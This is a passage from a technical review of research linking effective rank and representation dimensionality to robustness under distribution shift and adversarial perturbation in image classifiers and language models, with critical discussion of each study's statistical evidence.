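A similar conflict between resistance to corruption and resistance to attack had already appeared inside networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, controlled how much individual units specialise in one class. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* as

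$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. An extra term in the training loss pushed selectivity up or down throughout the hidden layers.

Lowering selectivity raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. But it also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, while raising selectivity made them less vulnerable. Data augmentation that improves robustness to corruption lowered selectivity, and adversarial training raised it.

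Networks with low selectivity also had higher-dimensional early layers, measured as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. Leavitt and Morcos then subtracted the activations for each clean image from those for its corrupted or attacked version and measured the dimensionality of the differences. In the early layers, attacks changed the activations along more directions than corruptions did, and both kinds of change were higher-dimensional in networks with low selectivity.

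This is better evidence than a correlation across existing networks, because the researchers changed selectivity directly and trained 20 ResNet-18s for each setting. But they did not change dimension independently of selectivity. The networks with low selectivity were also more sensitive to small input changes overall, which alone might explain their vulnerability. In ResNet-18, the difference in dimension appeared only in about the first nine layers, so it is weak evidence about the last-layer measures used to predict transfer.

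In *On 1/n Neural Representation and Robustness*, Nassar and colleagues (2020) imposed the $1/n$ spectrum of mouse visual cortex on artificial networks, and the networks became more robust to adversarial attacks. This fits the argument that a code with too flat a spectrum is too sensitive to small changes. It is weaker evidence for an exponent of exactly 1, since a somewhat steeper spectrum would suppress the low-variance directions even more.

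### When resisting attacks increases reliance on backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial attacks, can increase a network's reliance on spurious features. Its theory covers linear regression with core and spurious features. An attack with budget $\varepsilon$ increases the size of the prediction error by $\varepsilon$ times a norm of the weights, so training against it penalises that norm.

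The norm in the penalty depends on how the attack's size is limited. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes ($\ell_1$), the penalty is the largest absolute weight. If it is on the total squared change ($\ell_2$), the penalty is the ordinary length of the weight vector. If it is on the largest change to any one feature ($\ell_\infty$), the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are always equal in training, so that a model can predict equally well from either one or from a mixture. The table gives the damage per unit of budget:

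| Weights (core, spurious) | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core only: 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both: 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Both, with the spurious feature three times as large: 0.5, 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

When a model also uses the spurious feature, an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker must divide the perturbation budget between the two features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features by the full budget, so using the spurious feature helps only if it is larger than the core feature and therefore takes a bigger change to disrupt. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved examples with two core and three spurious features.

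They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet and related datasets. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so they measured the ratio of each network's OOD accuracy to its ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-C, which corrupts both object and background, the ratio was about the same as for standard networks. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, it was lower. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint, so this result alone does not establish that backgrounds caused the lower ratio.

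A more direct test used objects pasted onto new backgrounds, from either other images of the same class or random classes. Backgrounds from random classes reduced accuracy more in nine of the ten networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks than in the standard network. The same was true of five of the ten trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which fits the theory. For one ResNet-50, adversarial training almost doubled the relative drop, from 9.7% to 18.9%. For Waterbirds, a new linear readout was trained on the frozen networks. The gap between birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on the wrong ones was larger in all of the $\ell_2$ networks and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ ones than in standard networks.

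Spurious features can improve measured robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images so that the colour predicted the class to varying degrees. Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate under adversarial attack, as long as the correlation also held in the test data. A high score on an adversarial benchmark may therefore partly reflect a shortcut that will fail on data without the correlation.

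The trade-off has exceptions. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a linear classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature, using a small attack budget. Training on $\ell_\infty$-attacked data improved accuracy on a balanced test set when the spurious correlation was moderate. It also helped when the correlation was strong, provided the core feature separated the classes better than the spurious one.

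A simple example shows why separation matters. If the core feature has class means of 2 and −2 and the spurious one has means of 1 and −1, the core feature is twice as strong. An attack that moves all the means toward zero by 0.5 reduces their sizes to 1.5 and 0.5, which makes the core feature three times as strong. If the spurious feature starts out stronger, the same attack increases the spurious feature's advantage. Wang and colleagues found no consistent improvement under $\ell_2$ attacks. They used only synthetic data, and they point out that it is hard to measure how well a feature separates the classes in real images, so practitioners would have trouble telling in advance which case applies.

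## Effective rank and robustness in language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Language models also end in a linear readout, so the same measures apply to them. But in papers on language models, "effective rank" can describe either the model's representations or its readout weights.

### Representations and the unembedding matrix

A language model computes a vector for every token, using only that token and the ones before it. It predicts the next token from the last token's vector at the final layer, so this vector must contain all the information from the passage used in the prediction. Li and colleagues obtained a spectrum by running 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, through a model and computing the covariance of the last-token vectors.

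The readout is the *unembedding matrix* $W$, which has one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the representation $h$ to get a score for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i\cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}}$$

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) focus on the effective rank of $W$, which they compute from its singular values. In their models, $W$ has 50,304 rows and 64 to 768 columns.

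The effective rank of $W$ can change without affecting the model's predictions. Adding the same vector $c$ to every row shifts every score by $c\cdot h$, and this shift cancels when the scores are converted to probabilities. For example, four tokens with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) give an effective rank of 2, and adding (10, 0) to each row lowers it to 1.27. Real unembedding matrices have a large shared component. In one of the smallest models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained, the average cosine similarity between rows was 0.91, where 1 would mean that all rows point the same way. They also found little relation between the effective rank of $W$ and that of the representations, and advise against treating the two as interchangeable.

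### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked RankMe, a measure of effective rank, during the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish checkpoints from the whole run. The training loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again.

In the first phase, while the learning rate rose to its peak, the representations collapsed onto a few directions and the models produced repetitive text. In the second phase, RankMe grew two- to threefold. In the third, it fell as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The pattern appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in both intermediate and last layers, and with different text samples. The pattern isn't a strict rule, since OLMo-2-7B's representations expanded and compressed again late in training.

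(Effective rank also changes with depth inside a single trained model. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, found that it expands, stabilises and then concentrates from the early layers to the late ones in eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. These are phases of depth, not of training.)

Li and colleagues connect the expansion with memorising short phrases. They compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple lookup model, which finds the longest preceding string that also occurs in the training data and uses the frequencies of the tokens that followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of the matching strings were five tokens or shorter. Agreement with the lookup model peaked late in the expansion phase and then levelled off or declined slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly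 after that, during compression, which suggests that the models were by then using longer stretches of context. (Kulkarni and colleagues describe this finding the wrong way round, with low rank accompanying memorisation.)

Across each model's checkpoints, RankMe correlated with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, at between −0.62 and −0.89. SciQ accuracy improved during both expansion and compression, so the sign of the correlation depends on how many checkpoints come from each phase. As with the image checkpoints of Hazratian and Zia, training time alone could produce the correlation, which makes it weak support for low dimension. SciQ accuracy also does not measure robustness, because the test involves no distribution shift.

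### A toy model of expansion and compression

To find out why the phases occur, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Let $F$ contain the features of each example, let $W$ contain the readout weights with one column per class, and let $A$ contain the errors, meaning each predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class and minus 0 for the others. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent changes the features and the readout as follows:

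$$\dot F = -\eta A W^\top, \qquad \dot W = -\eta F^\top A$$

Each example's features move towards the weights of the correct class and away from those of the others. If the features and the readout start out balanced, they keep the same singular values, and each singular value changes at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i$$

where $g_i$ measures how well growth in direction $i$ would correct the current errors. Directions that are already large therefore tend to grow faster. This alone doesn't lower the effective rank, which ignores overall size. With singular values of 3 and 1, RankMe is 1.38, and it stays there if both double. If the first doubles while the second grows by only half, it falls to 1.25. Compression needs a larger $g_i$ in the leading direction as well.

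In the simulation, the common classes separated first. The features then spread out along both available dimensions as the model became more confident about those classes, and RankMe rose. Later the rare classes began to separate too. There were too few dimensions for each class to have its own, so the model reused the existing directions and put more of the new information into the larger one, which lowered RankMe.

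The last phase occurred only when some classes were more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than the classes needed. When all classes were equally common, RankMe kept rising. It also kept rising with three dimensions for four classes, which is enough because only differences between scores matter. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error also removed the compression. Language models meet both conditions, since a few words make up much of any text and the vocabulary is many times larger than the number of dimensions in the representation.

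The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce expansion followed by compression. Its features are linear and its inputs are orthogonal, so training on one example never changes the features of another. It therefore does not establish that the same mechanism operates in a transformer. It also contains no distribution shift, so it gives no reason to expect either phase to improve robustness.

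### Removing the largest directions

As mentioned earlier, OLMo-2-7B could answer SciQ questions almost as well without its ten largest directions as with them. Li and colleagues found the same in other models, and they also tested the 50 largest directions:

| Model | All directions | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
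| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |

Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The ten directions with the most variance are useless on their own, and the models do just as well without them.

Li and colleagues see this as a reason to use measures of the full spectrum, such as RankMe, instead of a few leading components. But those large directions can also dominate RankMe, so its value may change a lot when accuracy hardly changes.

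### What fine-tuning does to the spectrum

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further in several stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it on instructions paired with good responses. *Direct preference optimisation* trains it to favour the response that people preferred in each pair. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. In Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1, RankMe rose during the first two stages and fell during reinforcement learning, but this result comes from a single model and training recipe.

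The fall in RankMe accompanied a loss of variety. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reinforcement learning improved the model's results with 16 attempts per problem but worsened them with 256. This can happen, for example, if the model before training has a 2% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, so that it solves 28% of them within 16 attempts and 99% within 256, while the model after training always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. This drawback of reinforcement learning concerns variety on one set of problems, not robustness to a shift.

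To test robustness, Li and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned models had a lower loss on new conversations from Anthropic-HH but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions and responses. The increase was modest, and one of the paper's captions describes this out-of-distribution loss as levelling off or getting slightly worse.

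The researchers also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare these versions with the ones trained on Anthropic-HH. The Anthropic-HH versions won 14% of comparisons for early checkpoints and 9% for later ones. This drop doesn't directly measure lost robustness, because the test prompts suited the AlpacaFarm versions, and improvement in those versions would also lower the Anthropic-HH win rate. Anthropic-HH versions of late checkpoints also won nearly half the time against the Anthropic-HH version of the final checkpoint, so they had evidently not become much worse at chat.

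RankMe rose with longer pretraining in this experiment, and Li and colleagues suggest that a high-rank base model gains capability but becomes more sensitive to the fine-tuning data. However, each later checkpoint had also seen more text and reached a later point in a schedule that lowers the learning rate. Any of these differences, or something else that changes during training, could have made the model more sensitive. Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational.

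### Other explanations for fragile models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, explain a similar pattern without using effective rank. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did 2% to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not see this drop in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

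Springer and colleagues then trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run so that all checkpoints ended at the same learning rate. Adding random noise to the weights raised the loss more the longer a model had trained. Suppose extra training lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.9, but the increase caused by a fixed amount of noise grows from 0.1 to 0.3. The loss after adding noise then rises from 3.1 to 3.2. They found the same trend when they replaced the noise with fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

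*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that the learning-rate schedule causes the growing sensitivity to fine-tuning. If the loss along one parameter direction is $\tfrac12 s x^2$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta s$. Training is stable only if the curvature $s$ is below $2/\eta$, so lowering the learning rate lets the model settle where the loss curves more sharply. A fine-tuning step of ordinary size then does more damage.

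Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Runs with higher learning rates scored lower on general benchmarks, and their leading representation directions had rotated further from the base model's. A rotation can leave every eigenvalue, and therefore RankMe, unchanged.

Something similar happens in the weights. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 on mathematical reasoning. During supervised fine-tuning, the model's average score on six out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks fell from 55.3 at the best early checkpoint to 51.1 at the end, while its in-distribution score rose from 59.7 to 62.5. Reinforcement learning then brought the OOD score back up to 54.6.

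To look for the cause, they used a card game in which the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed during fine-tuning, and restoring the values from the best early checkpoint barely changed accuracy. Restoring some of the singular vectors recovered lost OOD accuracy in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model but had less effect on Qwen. The effective rank of these weight matrices therefore cannot explain the loss, since it depends only on the singular values.

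These results do not rule out the account that Li and colleagues propose. In their experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised RankMe and reinforcement learning lowered it. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning reduced OOD accuracy and reinforcement learning increased it. But the two experiments used different models, and Jin and colleagues analysed weights instead of representations. Measuring RankMe and OOD accuracy at the same checkpoints, with the amount of pretraining held fixed, would be a better test.

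### 108 models with controlled training

Kulkarni and colleagues had more control over the training conditions. They trained 108 models on the Pile, a large text collection, with 18 versions at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters. The versions differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate, final learning rate and number of training tokens. The OOD test was a collection of code in many programming languages.

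OOD loss followed ID loss almost along a straight line, as Miller and colleagues found for images. Effective rank also correlated with OOD loss, but only until the researchers controlled for how the models had been trained:

| Relation to OOD loss | Rank of unembedding matrix | Rank of representations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across all models | −0.67 | +0.83 |
| After removing linear effects of size and token count | −0.04 | 0.00 |
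| After controlling for all training choices | −0.13 | +0.12 |
| Extra variance explained in cross-validation | −0.004 | −0.009 |

A negative correlation means that models with a higher rank had a lower loss. In the first row, high rank seems to help in the unembedding matrix and hurt in the representations. Both effects almost vanish in the second row, so they mostly reflect model size and the amount of training data. In the last row, adding effective rank to a prediction based on size, computation and token count made the prediction slightly worse. Correcting with a fitted scaling law, a standard formula for loss as a function of size and data, left the correlations almost unchanged, at −0.69 and +0.80. The contrast with the second row suggests that the formula fitted these models poorly and left much of the effect of size in place.

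The training choices had strong effects on the effective rank of $W$, often without a matching improvement in ID loss:

| Change in training | Effective rank of $W$ | ID loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Higher peak learning rate | Changes little | Depends on model size |
| Higher learning rate at the end | Rises | Rises |
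| More training tokens | Rises | Falls |

Batch size probably matters because word frequencies are skewed, as they are in the toy model. Common words dominate the gradient in small batches and push many rows of $W$ in similar directions. For the last row of the table, the researchers used larger batches for larger token budgets to keep the number of training steps equal. Larger batches raise the rank by themselves, so the extra text may not have caused the increase.

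Low rank also didn't reliably make models worse. Pythia-14M gets worse late in pretraining as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops, and earlier researchers attributed the decline to that drop. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration except for the arrangement of its attention layers. Its rank didn't collapse, and it didn't get worse. A version trained with smaller batches and less data had a much lower rank, but its loss didn't rise.

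Low rank did seem to matter for quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Some of the smallest models had very low rank and performed well until they were quantised, then deteriorated badly. Here, sensitivity to a change in the weights goes with low rank, whereas Li and colleagues associate sensitivity with high rank. The two results concern different objects, which may be why they differ.

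The tests on final-layer representations are the more direct check on Li and colleagues' work. Once the researchers controlled for training choices, the effective rank of a base model's representations had almost no correlation with its loss on the original data after fine-tuning on Python code or mathematical web pages (0.02 and −0.05), so rank gave little indication of how much a model would forget. There was weak evidence that higher rank helps with the new task. On the mathematical pages, the controlled correlation between rank and fine-tuning loss was −0.31. Adding rank to the prediction explained another 3% of the variance for the mathematical pages and another 7% for Python code.

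These null results have limits. The effective rank of the representations varied little between training settings, so it couldn't predict much. All the models had only six layers, and even the largest had less than half as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model in which Li and colleagues found the three phases. The Pile also contains code, so the OOD test was a fairly mild shift. For the unembedding matrix, the controlled correlation between effective rank and performance went from 0.02 at 4 million parameters to −0.48 at 75 million, the only size at which it was statistically significant. With 18 models per size, this is weak evidence, but it leaves open whether effective rank is more informative for larger models.

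### Larger models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied compression in larger models, using mutual information instead of a spectrum. They estimated how much a model's representations reveal about its input, $I(X;Z)$, and about the text that follows, $I(Y;Z)$, and took the ratio

$$\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the model keeps little information about the input beyond what helps it predict the following text. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models first gained both kinds of information and then moved towards a ratio of 1. The 1-billion-parameter model did not, and drifted slowly away from it later in training. Li and colleagues used this smaller model in their fine-tuning experiment, so the results may not apply to larger models that do compress.

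Across 47 openly available models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The correlation was higher, at 0.76, for how well the representations distinguished responses people preferred from ones they rejected. Which information a model keeps may therefore matter more than how strongly it compresses. The benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning and knowledge but do not compare performance before and after a distribution shift.

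*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) links low dimensionality to better OOD performance, but it measures the number of parameter directions that fine-tuning needs to reach a set accuracy, not the dimensionality of the representations. The paper compares ways of writing out the reasoning in the training data for Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Writing a program and running it gave both the lowest intrinsic dimensionality and the best OOD performance at both sizes. This suggests that a solution may generalise better if it can be learned with fewer parameter directions, but the model's representations could still have a high effective rank.

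Training choices also matter in models much larger than those of Kulkarni and colleagues. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different levels of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In the small models, stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of both the unembedding matrix and the representations. If it also does so in larger models, those with a higher rank could adapt better to new tasks because of the weight decay, even if the rank itself contributes nothing.

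## Ranking many models, and predicting from weights alone

The 108 language models that Kulkarni and colleagues trained shared one basic design, but someone choosing from a public library has to compare ResNets with vision transformers, and models trained with labels with models trained without them. A single spectral number that ranked such a mixture by robustness would be very convenient, particularly if it could be computed from the weights without any data.

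### Fifty-two ImageNet classifiers

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with 1 to 306 million parameters. Networks with a higher participation ratio in the last layer tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.50 for representations of ImageNet photographs and 0.64 for representations of CIFAR-10 images. To control for size, Yadav fitted both quantities to the logarithm of the parameter count and correlated the residuals, which raised the correlations to 0.67 and 0.75.

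Yadav presents the CIFAR-10 result as evidence about transfer to OOD data, but it is weak evidence about robustness. An ImageNet classifier has no outputs for the CIFAR-10 classes, and Yadav's methods section describes no new readout for them, so the reported accuracy may be ImageNet accuracy. Even if it is CIFAR-10 accuracy, the images are enlarged from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 and belong to different classes from ImageNet's, and the score does not measure a drop from any baseline accuracy.

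The analysis also doesn't control for ImageNet accuracy. Suppose the correlation is 0.67 between the participation ratio and ID accuracy, and 0.95 between ID accuracy and OOD accuracy. If the participation ratio adds nothing to what ID accuracy predicts, it will still have a correlation of about 0.64 with OOD accuracy.

Yadav tried to show that dimension affects accuracy by adding noise to the last-layer activations of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the strongest noise level, the participation ratio of ResNet-18 rose from 9.8 to 229 and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. For DenseNet-121, the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 76 points. Across networks and noise levels, the two changes had a correlation of −0.94. But independent noise in every unit raises the participation ratio by adding variance in every direction, and it also obscures the signal, which could explain the whole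 loss of accuracy. The experiment also added noise to the activations, so it did not test a shift in the inputs.

A companion test kept only the leading principal components of ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points with nine components and by 3 points with eight. This is expected, since a ten-class readout needs at most nine directions, but the test used only clean images.

The correlation between participation ratio and accuracy changes sign across kinds of model. Among eight language encoders fine-tuned to classify sentiment, it was −0.96, and −0.90 after controlling for size. The task has only two classes, so better fine-tuning may just concentrate more of the variance in one direction.

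The sign may even change within a single architecture. Yadav trained three CIFAR-10 architectures twice, once to study training and once for the noise tests:

| Architecture | Training study | Noise tests |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% accuracy, ratio 4.1 | 86.8% accuracy, ratio 9.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.6% accuracy, ratio 3.8 | 85.9% accuracy, ratio 9.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.3% accuracy, ratio 4.2 | 88.4% accuracy, ratio 10.0 |

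Across the 11 architectures in the training study, a higher participation ratio went with higher accuracy. But each of these three architectures had a higher ratio in its less accurate version. Differences in how Yadav took the two sets of measurements could explain the reversal, but it is also well known in statistics that a trend across groups can reverse within each group.

### Simpson's paradox

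In *Simpson's paradox*, a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when someone pools the groups. Take two invented families of three models each:

| Family | Effective dimension | OOD gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30 | 20, 22, 24 points |
| B | 60, 70, 80 | 8, 10, 12 points |

Within each family, the gap is 2 points wider for every ten additional dimensions, and the correlation is exactly 1. Fitting a single line to all six models reverses the relationship, with the gap about 2 points narrower for every ten additional dimensions and a correlation of −0.84.

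Family B might have wider layers and more varied training data than family A, but be robust only because of the data. The pooled trend would still help someone choose between an A model and a B model, as long as future families combined width and data in the same way. It would mislead anyone choosing between two versions of A, or trying to make A more robust by raising its dimension. Controlling for parameter count wouldn't necessarily help, because the families could be the same size.

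Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found a real case among about 150 image classifiers that the contest's organisers had released. Using only the weights, they computed the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for each layer and fitted a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-a}$, to the density of the large ones. The number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$ then falls as $\lambda^{1-a}$, so the $i$th largest eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-1/(a-1)}$ and the decay exponent is $1/(a-1)$. Density exponents of 2 and 3 correspond to decay exponents of 1 and 0.5, so a larger density exponent means a *flatter* spectrum.

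Martin and Mahoney compared four groups of networks from a set of 54 trained on photographs of house numbers. Each group had a fixed depth but varied in batch size, dropout or weight decay. In every group, the exponent fell as test accuracy rose, with rank correlations from −0.25 to −0.87, but across the pooled groups it rose with accuracy. The largest eigenvalue tended to rise with accuracy within groups but fell with it across the pooled groups.

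Multiplying each layer's exponent by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue removed the paradox for these networks. However, the combined number was nearly useless in five of the six groups trained on CIFAR-10, where its rank correlations with accuracy were between −0.06 and 0.10. These results concern ordinary test accuracy rather than robustness, so they are only a warning about method.

### From weights to representations

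In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) argue that spectral statistics have looked like weak predictors of OOD gaps because researchers pooled models whose spectra mean different things. They propose comparing only models with the same architecture and training method, and choosing a separate weight statistic for each group.

Why should weights reveal anything about representations? Bae and colleagues start from a network with no nonlinearities, in which each layer adds a linear transformation of its input to that input:

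$$X_{\ell+1}=X_\ell(I+W_\ell)$$

The final representations are then $F = X_0M$, where $M$ is the product of all the factors $(I+W_\ell)$. If the inputs $X_0$ vary equally in every direction, the spectrum of $F$ depends only on $M$, so the weights determine its stable rank exactly.

A single layer determines it only loosely. Write $M=P(I+W_\ell)Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the products of the layers before and after. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number of a matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For round inputs, the stable rank of $F$ can differ from that of $I+W_\ell$ by a factor of up to

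$$\kappa(P)^2\,\kappa(Q)^2$$

If both condition numbers are 2, the factor is 16. Each model has its own error, so ranking two such models correctly is guaranteed only if their layers' stable ranks differ by a factor of 256. If both condition numbers are 10, the factor for one model is 10,000, which is more than the number of units in most layers. The bound therefore gives a reason why weights could stand in for representations, but it doesn't guarantee that they do in a real transformer, which is also nonlinear.

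### The stable-rank theorem

The theorem concerns two versions of a model in the same group, with source representations $F$ and $F'$ and a linear probe on top. Under six assumptions, if $F'$ has the higher stable rank, it also has the larger OOD gap:

$$\text{gap}(F')-\text{gap}(F)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)q-\delta\;>\;0$$

Here $q$ is the difference in target error that the assumptions imply, and $\delta$ is the probability that an approximation in the proof fails.

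Most of the work happens in the assumptions. $F'$ must resemble $F$ in its strong directions and have additional variance in many weak ones. The class signal must have the same strength $c$ in every direction. The margin of every correctly classified example (its distance from the decision boundary, in effect) must lie close to one number that depends only on the spectrum:

$$G=\sqrt c\;\frac{\sum_k x_k/(x_k+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k/(x_k+\varepsilon)^2}}$$

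The $x_k$ are the squared singular values of the representations, and $\varepsilon$ is the probe's ridge penalty. The shift must add isotropic Gaussian noise of the same size to both models' representations, and $\delta$ must be small enough to keep the bound positive. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the target error is about $\Phi(-G/s)$.

With a penalty of 0.1 and with $c$ and $s$ both equal to 1, three small spectra give the following:

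| Squared singular values | Stable rank | $G$ | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1 | 5 | 2.24 | 1.3% |
| Five of 1 and ten of 0.01 | 5.1 | 1.55 | 6.1% |
| Seven of 1 | 7 | 2.65 | 0.4% |

The ten weak directions barely raise the stable rank, but the probe gives them weights that let in a lot of noise. Adding two more strong directions raises the stable rank far more and makes the model *more* robust. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions exclude strong additional directions, and Bae and colleagues say that a change in stable rank alone need not cause a larger gap. As in the linear regression examples, the harm comes from weak directions that the readout uses, and stable rank is a poor way to find them.

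The assumption of equal noise is also a serious restriction, since the same blur can affect two networks very differently.

### 116 models in 15 groups

Bae and colleagues tested the idea on 116 models of images, text, speech, proteins, DNA and time series. They froze each model, trained a linear probe on source data and measured how much accuracy it lost on target data. There were 15 groups, with 5 to 16 models each. The table shows the statistic they chose for each group and whether a higher value went with a larger or a smaller OOD gap:

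| Weight statistic | Larger gap | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the weights | GPT-style text models, DNA models | |
| Variation in weight size between layers | Protein generators, speech models | RWKV text models |
| Average stable rank | BERT-style text models, time-series models | Protein encoders |
| Share of the spectrum that looks like random weights | CLIP-style models, DINO, supervised vision transformers, Swin | |
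| Variation in stable rank between layers | | Convolutional networks |
| Average power-law exponent | | Mamba-2 text models |
| Entropy of the exponents across layers | Mamba text models | |

RWKV, Mamba and Mamba-2 are language models that process text recurrently instead of with attention. In five of the 15 groups, the statistic comes from the size of the weights, which does not affect effective dimension, so those groups are at most indirect evidence about dimension.

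The correlation for each group is the median of several rank correlations, each computed with one model left out. Bae and colleagues then averaged the absolute values over groups and compared ways of grouping the same 116 models:

| Grouping | Number of groups | Mean absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.245 |
| By training method | 4 | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 8 | 0.745 |
| By both | 15 | 0.824 |
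| By both, using parameter count | 15 | 0.686 |

Within the 15 groups, the chosen statistics put 92% of the 454 possible pairs of models in the right order.

### How much of this is selection?

Part of the increase from 0.245 to 0.824 comes from using smaller groups, so it is weaker evidence that pooling hides the signal than it appears. Even if a statistic is unrelated to robustness, its rank correlation in a group of $n$ models has a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.09 for 116 models and 0.5 for five. Splitting a collection into smaller groups and averaging the absolute correlations would therefore raise the average even if the statistic were random.

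Choosing the best statistic for each group raises it further. With five models, an unrelated statistic has about an 8% chance of a correlation of at least 0.9, positive or negative. If you try ten independent statistics, the chance that at least one reaches that level is 58%, and the chance that at least one gives a perfect ranking is 15%. Real candidates overlap, and Bae and colleagues used theory to narrow them down, so the true figures are lower. But they chose the final statistic and its sign using the same OOD results they report, and they acknowledge that their p-values don't correct for this. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't solve the problem, because they had already used every model to make the choice. The 92% is an in-sample figure for the same reason.

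They also excluded DistilBERT, two small ESM-2 protein models and a large DNA model because these four broke the pattern. Such choices can change the results drastically. For the protein encoders, what appears to be the same measure of average stable rank correlated at +0.75 with the gap in an analysis based partly on earlier model lists, and at −0.89 with the final list.

The explanations are also flexible. For the GPT-style models, an overview in the appendix lists a different statistic from the one in the main table, with the opposite sign. For time-series models, the text explains why a higher stable rank should make a model more robust, but the reported correlation of +0.71 means that a higher stable rank went with a larger gap.

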